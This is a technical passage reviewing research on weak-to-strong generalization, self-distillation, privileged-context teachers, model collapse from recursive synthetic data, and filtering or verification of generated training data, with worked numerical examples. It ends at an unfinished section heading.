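Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear students that train until they fit every label exactly. When a student has more parameters than examples, many settings of the parameters fit the labels, and training finds the one with the smallest values. Each example gives the student one more direction in which it can follow the teacher. The student needs enough examples to learn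 much of the truth, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's noise.

When there are fewer labels than student features, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. When there are fewer features than labels, the features filter out the teacher's errors, and extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise. The student does not need more capacity than its teacher for this to work. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in a 2025 study of language model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, where the student's advantage shrank toward zero beyond a certain number of teacher-labeled examples, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

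### How overtraining can undo the correction

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can learn something its teacher cannot, and then lose it. The experiments use artificial images made of three patches, two with signals that indicate the class and one with noise. Some signals are easy for the teacher, a linear model, to use. Others are hard because they appear in two opposite versions that cancel out when the teacher adds them up. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one.

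In the main experiment, 40% of the images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher had to guess on images with only hard signals, so its best possible accuracy was about 85% (70% plus half of 30%), and it reached 85.1%.

The student, a nonlinear network, received many wrong labels for images that contained only hard signals. But the teacher used the easy signals to correctly label images that contained both kinds, and those images taught the student what the hard signals meant. Similarly, if someone who can recognize dogs only by their faces labels photographs that also show tails, a learner can use those labels to recognize dogs from behind. This gets around the blind spots in Wu and colleagues' analysis because hard signals often appear alongside easy ones.

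Oh and colleagues prove that with enough images, and if training stops at the right moment, the student gives the true label for every training image, including those the teacher got wrong. With 20,000 images, the student became almost perfect on new images while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. With further training, it agreed with more of those labels and its accuracy on new images fell. In such experiments, the student's final accuracy was often no better than the teacher's.

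The researchers observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. They suggest that once the student has fitted the correct labels, they have little further effect on training, while the wrong labels keep pushing the student to change its answers. Eventually the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones, and the student starts to lose the hard signals.

A student that fits every label, including the wrong ones, can still beat its teacher. This happened with 2,000 images, where most of what the student memorized was noise specific to single images, which did little harm on new images. With only 75 images, the student also fitted every label but learned too little about the hard signals to improve much on the teacher.

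A test with handwritten digits produced a similar but much noisier pattern. The researchers dimmed some digits to make them hard to read and had the models judge whether pairs of digits were odd or even. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 training examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

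### Misleading patterns in the data

Random mistakes are relatively easy to filter out. It is harder to filter out spurious correlations, which are patterns that usually predict the right answer but have nothing to do with why it is right, such as snow in photographs of wolves. Similarly, most photographs of cows show pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found that whether a student improves on its teacher depends on the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, in the data that trained the teacher and in the data the teacher labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always improves on its teacher, given enough labels, but if they differ, it can do worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels.

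The formulas are simple for a student whose way of representing backgrounds has nothing in common with its teacher's. Let ℓ be the share of unusual examples in the teacher's training data and u their share in the student's. If half of the test examples are unusual and the student has unlimited labels, the two errors are proportional to

teacher: p + (0.5 − ℓ)² × D
student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² × D.

Here p, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of backgrounds is, and D measures how differently the teacher represents the two groups. Suppose p is 2, D is 20 and ℓ is 0.4. The teacher's error is then 2.2. If u is also 0.4, the student's error is 1, but if u is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's.

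A student that ignores backgrounds learns the teacher's average answer across the backgrounds in the student's training data. That average is most accurate when those backgrounds appear in the same mix as in the teacher's training data. When the two models represent backgrounds more similarly, the student filters out less of the teacher's error and gains less.

The theory is about linear regression and assumes that both models could represent the truth. Liu and colleagues also tested it on four sets of photographs, including one in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, students did better if their own data included more of the unusual examples. But when the teacher had trained on heavily unbalanced data, balancing the student's data made the student less accurate. A developer trying to correct a teacher's known bias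 could easily make this mistake.

Liu and colleagues retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's training data was unbalanced, part of the improvement probably came from removing unusual examples, which brought the mix of the student's data closer to that of the teacher's.

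### A bias that the student can easily learn

The results so far depend on some difference between the teacher's error and what the student learns. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) examines a case with no such difference. Teacher and student are both linear models with the same inputs, and the teacher has a consistent bias that the student can fully represent.

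Training balances the teacher's labels against the student's original behavior, and a number η sets how strongly it holds the student to that behavior. If T is the teacher's squared bias and S is the student's squared bias before training, the student's expected error is at least

(T + η²S) / (1 + η)².

The student inherits the teacher's whole bias when η is zero and keeps its own bias when η is very large. If T and S are both 1, the bound never falls below 0.5, so no value of η in between removes the error. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, because a student that can copy its teacher exactly has no misfit and so no guaranteed gain.

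In one of their language-model examples, Somerstep and colleagues had a small model, Falcon-7B, answer questions in the style of a pirate, then fine-tuned the more capable GPT-3.5 on the answers. Before this, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterwards, it wrote in pirate style that it would come up with some, but gave none. One answer is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a student can pick up a teacher's poor answers along with the style it was meant to learn.

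To fix this, the researchers put some of the pirate answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it write new answers to the remaining questions. Falcon-7B had named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman. The developer can then train the strong model on these rewritten answers. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, rewriting overcomes the limits of direct training if the strong model already has the knowledge it needs. The strong model then takes only the style from the weak teacher and supplies the facts itself.

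### From linear models to language models

Most of these theorems are about linear models, and language models are not linear. Wu and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing out that very wide neural networks behave during training much like linear models with fixed features. They also cite Malladi and colleagues (2023), who found that a similar approximation describes the fine-tuning of language models fairly well. Treating a model's features as fixed is more reasonable for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because fine-tuning changes the model much less.

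The approximation is weakest when training changes the features, which can happen when training is long or intensive. Oh and colleagues' student does learn new features, but it is a two-layer network with artificial images. The exact formulas are therefore unlikely to predict how much a language model will gain from a particular teacher. The general claim that a student inherits what it easily learns has better support, because it also fits an experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which the gain almost disappeared when they made imitation trivial.

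The errors that a student filters out are mostly ones it could reproduce only by memorizing them one at a time, such as random slips and reactions to details that its own representation ignores. It inherits systematic errors that fit patterns it already represents well. For example, if a teacher always prefers the longer of two replies, a language model can learn that rule at least as easily as it can learn what makes a reply good. Burns and colleagues' concern about imitation suggests that human mistakes are also of this kind. If so, a student may filter out less of a human teacher's error than of a small model's, even when the two teachers are equally accurate.

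## Models trained on their own predictions

Self-distillation gives the student no head start in ability over its teacher, and in the simplest version no new examples either. The procedure has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on labeled examples.
2. The trained model predicts the answer to each example, usually as a set of probabilities.
3. The developer starts a new model of the same design from fresh random parameters and trains it on these predictions, with or without the original labels.
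4. The new model can then teach a third, and so on.

### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that students trained this way consistently made fewer errors than their teachers. Student image classifiers reached error rates of 3.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 15.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. These students also trained on the true labels. The teacher had already trained on the same labels, but the students could learn from them directly instead of relying only on what the teacher had retained.

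The researchers considered two reasons why a teacher's predictions might help a student. First, if the teacher gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a truck and an 8% chance of showing a car, the student can learn that trucks look like cars, which it can't learn from the label "truck" alone. Second, the teacher's confidence may act as a weight that makes doubtful labels count for less. If the teacher gives the labeled category only a 40% chance, that label has about 40% of its usual effect on the student.

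The gains leveled off after several generations. Averaging the predictions of different generations improved accuracy further, which suggests that the generations made partly different mistakes. Each student started from different random parameters, so it may have learned to use features that its teacher had ignored.

### Random and consistent labeling errors

Suppose a model learns from ten similar film reviews, eight labeled positive and two labeled negative. It partly memorizes and partly generalizes, so its prediction for each review is halfway between that review's label and the average of all ten labels. A second model learns from the first one's predictions in the same way.

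| Reviews | Original label | First model's chance of "positive" | Second model's chance of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labeled positive | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Two labeled negative | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If all ten reviews are positive, the two negative labels are random errors. The first model repeats them, and the second corrects them. But suppose the reviews are sarcastic and all ten are really negative. Then the labeler was fooled eight times, and the second model gets the other two wrong as well. The calculation is the same in both cases, because self-distillation strengthens the majority label among similar examples. If the labeler had been fooled all ten times, both models would be 100% sure of the wrong answer.

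The same process can also erase a real distinction. If the two negative labels are correct and the other eight reviews are positive, the second model loses something the first had learned.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyze this trade-off for models that training discourages from fitting complicated functions. They split the labels into separate patterns and show that each round of training keeps a fraction

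d / (c + d)

of each pattern. Here d is large for patterns that the model fits easily, and c measures how strongly training favors simple functions.

Suppose the truth is a simple pattern of strength 10, with d = 9, and the labels also contain random noise of strength 6 in a pattern with d = 1. If c stays at 1, each round keeps 90% of the true pattern and half of the noise. (In the full analysis, c changes from round to round.)

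| Model | True pattern kept (out of 10) | Noise kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the labels | 9.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| After one round of self-distillation | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| After two rounds | 7.3 | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| After three rounds | 6.6 | 0.4 | 12.0 |

The first round removes more noise than true signal, but by the third round the model is worse than it was at the start. Mobahi and his co-authors prove that repeated rounds leave the model with fewer and fewer patterns until it predicts zero everywhere. Their neural network experiments fit this account. A consistent error in an easily learned pattern would shrink by only 10% per round, the same rate as the true signal in that pattern.

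These gains are compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the second model only gives less weight to the parts of the labels that were mostly noise. If little noise remains, there may be no gain. For example, EleutherAI's students did not consistently improve when retrained on their own labels.

### A student with no advantage over its teacher

Self-distillation in that analysis works by repeatedly simplifying the model. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a student can beat its teacher even without early stopping or any penalty on complexity. In the first part of their "active-bottleneck" paper, teacher and student are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their examples exactly. The student learns only from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

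In one simulation, each model had 400 parameters, and the teacher learned from 200 noisy examples. A student trained on 400 or more of the teacher's answers could work out every parameter and would copy the teacher exactly. With fewer answers, it would keep only what the teacher had learned in the directions covered by the student's inputs.

This loss can be useful because it is uneven. The shares the student keeps in the 400 directions add up to m on average, and it keeps more in the directions where the inputs vary most. Where they vary little, the teacher's estimates are largely noise. The new inputs have no true labels, but they show how inputs vary, which determines what the student keeps. If inputs varied equally in every direction, the student would lose truth and error in the same proportion and could not improve on the teacher.

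With moderately noisy labels, the simulated student began to beat its teacher at about 17 inputs and lost its advantage as the number of inputs approached 400. When the variation was more concentrated in a few directions and the labels were noisier, the student did better than its teacher with one or two inputs, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

Equal capacity is not always enough for the student to improve. In the second part of the paper, teacher and student each have their own random set of features, and the student can improve only if it has more features than the teacher.

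### The same model with extra context

In recent language-model versions, the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use the following procedure for math problems:

1. The model receives a problem and writes an attempt. In this role it is the student.
2. A copy of the model receives the problem together with a correct solution and reads the student's attempt. At each point, it computes how likely each possible next word would be. This copy is the teacher, and it writes nothing itself.
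3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For example, one problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. In the solution, the derivative is 6x + 2, so the answer is 14. If the student has written "6x" and is about to write a minus sign, the teacher will probably assign a higher probability to a plus sign, and training can correct the mistake where it occurs.

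The solution is an outside signal of the kind that raises the information limit. The student's input never includes it, but the teacher's probabilities can pass some of its content to the student. They could pass on content from a wrong solution too.

Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on problems from three math competitions. After 100 training steps, average accuracy had risen from 37.1% to 42.5% for the smallest model, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the middle one and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the largest. The best scores during training were higher (43.4%, 63.6% and 64.8%), but selecting them requires knowing the test results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered the average for all three models.

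The teacher can see feedback on the student's attempt instead of a worked solution. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write programs and then showed the teacher any error messages, such as a division by zero on line 73. If another of the student's attempts had passed the tests, the teacher saw that too. Accuracy on 131 programming problems rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only whether each attempt succeeded.

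In a shorter run, students solved 39.9% of the problems when the teacher saw only the output of failed programs, 42.6% when it saw only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it saw both. The last student overtook its teacher, which had solved 42.5% with both kinds of help before training. A student whose teacher never changed still reached 48.8%, probably because better attempts gave that teacher better examples too.

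The programming result may not show how well the method works on new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that the students were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, although half of the test cases were hidden during training. Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry experiment used separate test questions, and there the same model improved from 41.2% to 80.9%, while GRPO reached 74.5%. But the chemistry questions were of only six main types, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

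A model has to be capable enough to use the help it gets. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method clearly beat GRPO with larger Qwen3 models, but only slightly with small ones, and not at all with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores teachers by how well their corrections point toward successful answers. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution scored two to three times as high as larger outside teachers. But for a 1.7-billion-parameter student on one set of reading questions, an outside teacher with 8 billion parameters scored highest.

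### Why correct solutions can make a student worse

Kim and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 problems that were difficult for it. Without help, it got 30% right, and its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including 182 expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe". When given the solution, it got 98% right, and its answers averaged about 1,900 tokens, including only nine expressions of doubt.

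The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems, and on MATH500, an easier test.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 65.5 |

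Checking the answers would not have prevented this failure because none of them was wrong. The teacher had seen the solution, so it could go straight to it. The student learned to write the same way, but without the solution, this habit makes it commit to an answer too early and stop looking for mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40% when the student was trained on its own attempts, as in the methods of Zhao and of Hübotter. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was given a shortened solution, and more when the teacher's parameters followed the student's, probably because each became more confident by learning from the other.

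To test whether the missing expressions of doubt caused the decline, the researchers penalized words like "wait" during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell again, though less than with self-distillation. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), reports that the DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 30% after it trained on its own reasoning with such expressions suppressed. The drop is only six problems, but the three Qwen models in the experiment also got worse.

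The same method may have helped in chemistry because the problems varied less. With up to 128 training problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on those problems and made answers much shorter, but with 512 it fell behind reinforcement learning. A model trained on a few kinds of question can learn to answer them directly, but on unfamiliar questions it needs to notice and correct its mistakes.

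### Does the student learn from the solution at all?

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that students do not gain knowledge from these solutions. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% when they trained it to match a teacher that had seen the solution. Zhao and colleagues' successful method modifies the objective to limit how much any single word can contribute to the measured difference between the two models. He and colleagues found that training with this modified objective raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 26.3% to 49.6%, but moved the student away from its teacher.

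A simplified case with two possible next words shows how this can happen. Suppose the student gives "so" a 60% chance and "wait" a 40% chance, while the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. Ordinary training would move the student toward 80% and 20%. The limit is so low that, in effect, it removes the pull toward any word that the teacher prefers more than the student does, in this case "so". He and colleagues prove that the student then trains toward a different target, in which "so" gets only the student's own probability multiplied by the teacher's total for all such words:

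"so": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
"wait": 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

The student becomes more likely to write "wait", although the teacher considers it less likely.

He and colleagues then deliberately trained students to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 27.1% to 73.8%, and its answers became almost four times as long. When the teacher received the solution to a different problem, the student still reached 71.5%. Relevant and irrelevant solutions both made the teacher less likely to use words like "maybe" and "check", so moving away from either teacher made the student reason for longer. When the training pushed the student away too strongly, every answer eventually hit the length limit and accuracy fell to zero.

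Much of this gain probably came from an ability the model already had. Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode" for long reasoning, which He and colleagues kept off throughout. Zhao and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% with thinking mode on, under somewhat different test settings. Training away from the teacher may therefore have restored a way of reasoning that the test had disabled.

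Other evidence suggests that the content of the solution matters less than one would expect. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), students did better on average when the teacher saw an unrelated problem and its solution than when it saw only the correct answer. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse under every condition tested. He et al. also tried a larger and much more accurate teacher. Its student averaged 53.6% across seven tests when the teacher saw only the problems, and 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solutions.

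The argument is less convincing for Hübotter and colleagues' results. Their students were more accurate than students trained with GRPO, with answers less than a third as long on average, so longer reasoning cannot explain the advantage. Different kinds of feedback also produced different gains. The extra context probably does teach the student something when the questions are similar enough for the same correction to be useful again. For varied math problems, it seems to mainly affect how long the student reasons.

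### Confidence without the evidence

In the film-review example, self-distillation made the model less sure of most of its answers. Giving the teacher extra context tends to make the student more sure. Suppose a student solves a problem 60% of the time, but a teacher that has seen the solution solves it 95% of the time. The teacher can reasonably state 95% confidence. Training then moves the student toward the same figure, although it will not have the solution when it answers a user. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever the extra context helps on average, the teacher's chance of success overstates the student's.

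In their experiments, average confidence rose for both models on both tasks, but accuracy rose by more in every case, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. They nevertheless describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, which left it still badly overconfident. Larger models had the same problem, with students from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stating confidence close to 100%.

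Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each training problem several times without help, and the share of correct attempts becomes the confidence it learns to state. If five of eight attempts are right, the target is 62.5%. On the tool-use task described earlier, this lowered Qwen3-8B's average confidence to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%, and raised its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones from 0.085 to 0.555.

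On science questions, the same method made the model underconfident, with 38.2% confidence and 50.0% accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to a new subject. After training on tool use, the model's confidence on chemistry questions was off by about 36 percentage points on average, compared with 60 points after ordinary self-distillation. The method also requires a way to check the attempts, normally against known answers.

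## Training on generated text: collapse, filtering and checking

In self-distillation, the examples usually come from people or the world, and the model supplies only the predictions. When a model writes the training text, the student depends on it for the examples too. The teacher can then harm the student by leaving out rare cases, even if nothing it writes is false.

### Copies of copies

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which sets in when each generation of models trains on text generated by the previous one. The models first lose rare cases, such as unusual words or events. Later their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

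The same thing happens to a simple bell curve. Suppose the heights of a town's adults have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which makes the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) 100. A program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 of these adults, draws 100 invented heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on.

The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so a curve fitted in the most direct way is slightly too narrow. With n values per round, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each time. With 100 values, it shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds

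0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so only about 37% of the original variance is left. The average drifts too, because each sample's average is a little off and later rounds have no way to correct it. By the hundredth round it is typically about 8 cm from the true average, while the curve's standard deviation has fallen to about 6 cm. The final model is both wrong and too sure of itself.

Statisticians often correct for the narrowness by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that this keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. The variance still shrinks to zero in every run, and the average over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs before it shrinks. The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to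 the sample size, so collapse is slow when samples are large. In a similar model of word frequencies, a word that appears 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, compared with at most about 3% for a word that appears once.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. Each new generation trained only on text generated by the previous one, and later generations became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

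### Keeping the real data

Developers rarely discard their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compare training each new model only on newly generated text with training it on that text plus all the earlier data. For linear models, they can calculate the result exactly. The table sets the first model's squared error at 1.

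| Training data for each new model | Error of the nth model | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | n | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's output, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The real data and all output so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

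Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories were consistent with this. Error rose from round to round when the researchers replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they added to it. Image models were a partial exception. Their error rose slowly even when all the real photographs of faces stayed in the training data, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces they generated.

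Keeping the real data limits the damage, but it does not make a student better than its teacher. In the linear case, later models still have up to 64% more error than the first one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports more generally that the final model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone if the mix contains enough synthetic text.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a bounded error can still stop falling. Average scores may also hide some of the loss. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a Llama 3 model trained on accumulated synthetic data tended to improve on the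 kinds of math problem it was already good at and get worse at those it was bad at.

### Generating, checking and retraining

Collapse experiments mostly use whatever the model writes. Developers usually select. An early and influential method for this is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *STaR*. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions:

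1. The model sees a few worked solutions, then writes its own reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The developer keeps the successful attempts and removes the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything kept, and the improved version returns to step 1.

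The researchers used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on five-choice questions about everyday life rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a model about 30 times larger, trained the same way, reached 73.0%. On grade-school math problems, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%.

GPT-J generated all the reasoning it learned from, so the outside signal was the answer key. This kind of selection needs some correct answers to start from. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin improving this way even on addition. The method may also make the model less well calibrated. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes this as a frequent result of training that rewards only accuracy.

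A model can produce good answers without being able to identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. A new model trained on ten million of the first model's unchecked answers did worse than the first model. Training on only the accurate answers nearly doubled the new model's accuracy.

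### How good does the filter have to be?

The check in that experiment was perfect, but a much cruder one can help. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and a filter keeps 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter keeps 285 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The kept set is

285 / (285 + 70) ≈ 80%

right, although the generator is usually wrong and the filter makes mistakes of both kinds.

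Feng and colleagues calculate what a student can learn from such a set. Let φ be the share of right answers that the filter keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones. The student succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

For this filter, half of the kept answers are wrong when the generator's error rate reaches 1 / (1 + 0.10/0.95), or about 90.5%. This limit is well above the generator's actual error rate of 70%. The student can learn from the correct majority of kept answers below the limit, but it learns the opposite of the truth above it.

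The theorem covers a simple kind of classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels, and it guarantees perfect accuracy only with unlimited data. It also assumes that the filter keeps or rejects each example independently. With fewer examples or a more complicated task, a student trained on data that is 80% correct could be well below perfect accuracy, or even below 80%.

### When the filter shares the generator's mistakes

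The calculation changes if the generator and the filter are wrong for the same reasons. Suppose 400 of the 700 wrong answers come from an error that the filter also makes. The filter then keeps 95% of those 400, the same rate as for correct answers, and 10% of the other 300.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Kept by the original filter | 285 | 70 | 80% |
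| Kept by a filter that shares the misconception | 285 | 410 | 41% |

Even the original filter could do harm if its 70 mistakes were all alike, because a student is much more likely to learn consistent errors than scattered ones. If all 70 were about compound interest, and the filter had kept hardly any right answers about it, the student would learn to get compound interest wrong, even though 80% of the kept answers were right.

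A more capable model does not always select better training data. Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write summaries of news articles and tried several ways to choose the best ones for training a new copy. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but the ones it selected were about as useful for training as a random selection. Llama 2's selection worked better, and the student trained on it surpassed the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favored summaries that were easy to learn from. The larger pool of articles also brought in new information.

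Repeated filtering gives the filter more and more influence over the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly generates data, discards what a verifier rejects and retrains on the rest. The paper proves that linear models trained this way eventually converge to the estimate built into the verifier. A stricter verifier changes how fast they converge but not the estimate they reach.

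In the height example, suppose the verifier accepts only values fairly close to 172 cm, while the true average is 170. A model that starts at 165 improves until it reaches 170, then gets worse as it approaches 172. The early gains can be large. After 40 rounds of filtered training, an image model that had first learned handwritten digits from only 500 examples produced sharp digits that looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000. The student surpassed its original teacher only because it was also learning from the verifier.

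### Using the model's own vote as the filter

When there is no answer key, some developers let the model answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This filter accepts any wrong answer that the model gives consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards the wrong answer, so the model gives it more often. The share of questions whose most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable on the hardest questions, where a check would be most useful.

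Majority votes nevertheless work well as training labels in many experiments. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. When a model trains on many questions at once, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for the rest. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push the model in the same direction as each other. In the five models tested, the errors in majority votes were about as scattered as random ones, and a training step based on votes moved the model in almost the same direction as a step based on true answers.

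This held for individual steps at every stage of training the researchers examined. Over a full run, training on true answers still worked better, perhaps because small shared errors add up over many steps or because the model's votes become more uniform. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that wrong self-generated labels were the main cause of breakdowns in training. Correcting a small, well-chosen share of them restored the gains, but correcting other wrong labels did not prevent the breakdown.

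Another remedy is to choose an answer by vote and then check it with a separate system. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Models trained with this check improved steadily, while models rewarded for their own confidence improved at first and then collapsed. Still, only 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were correct. Lean almost never accepts a faulty proof, and most of the errors occurred because the system mistranslated problems from ordinary language into Lean.

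### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Checking outputs against a perfect answer key can still let bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of a set of five-choice questions and guesses on the other 70%. One guess in five is right, so it answers 30% + 14% = 44% of the questions correctly. A filter that checks only answers keeps all 44%, and almost a third of those are lucky guesses. Training on these guesses gives the student correct answers but no sound reasons for them.

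Zelikman and colleagues found that some of GPT-J's reasoning only asserted that the answer had whatever property the question asked for. They also tried making the model's attempts more random, to get more correct answers to train on. This produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless.

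Later models still have this problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six kinds of faulty solution that reach a correct answer, including "miracle steps", in which the model gives the right result without showing how it was derived. In *FAPO* (2025), the share of such flawed solutions stayed near 30% while the model's accuracy rose. Rewarding them seemed to help early in training, when they gave the model a quick way to reach right answers, but to hold it back later by reinforcing unreliable habits. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) therefore adds a trained classifier that judges the reasoning as well as the answer, though the classifier can make mistakes. Checking the reasoning and the answer also does not reveal other traits that the student may pick up from the same text.

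Some recent results make it less clear how much correctness matters. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to write 48,000 solutions, of which 22,222 had the right answer and 25,778 the wrong one. It trained some students only on the solutions with right answers and others only on those with wrong answers, and the second group improved almost as much as the first. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests that this may be because a solution with a wrong answer often consists mainly of correct steps, with one or two errors.

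These students probably learned how to work through a problem at length more than they learned any particular fact. That would fit He and colleagues' finding that irrelevant solutions improved a student's math scores about as much as relevant ones. The finding does not mean that a developer could teach a model chemistry from false statements about chemistry. A filter on final answers may matter little when the student is learning a general method, but a great deal when it has to learn the content of the answers.

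### Outplaying the players

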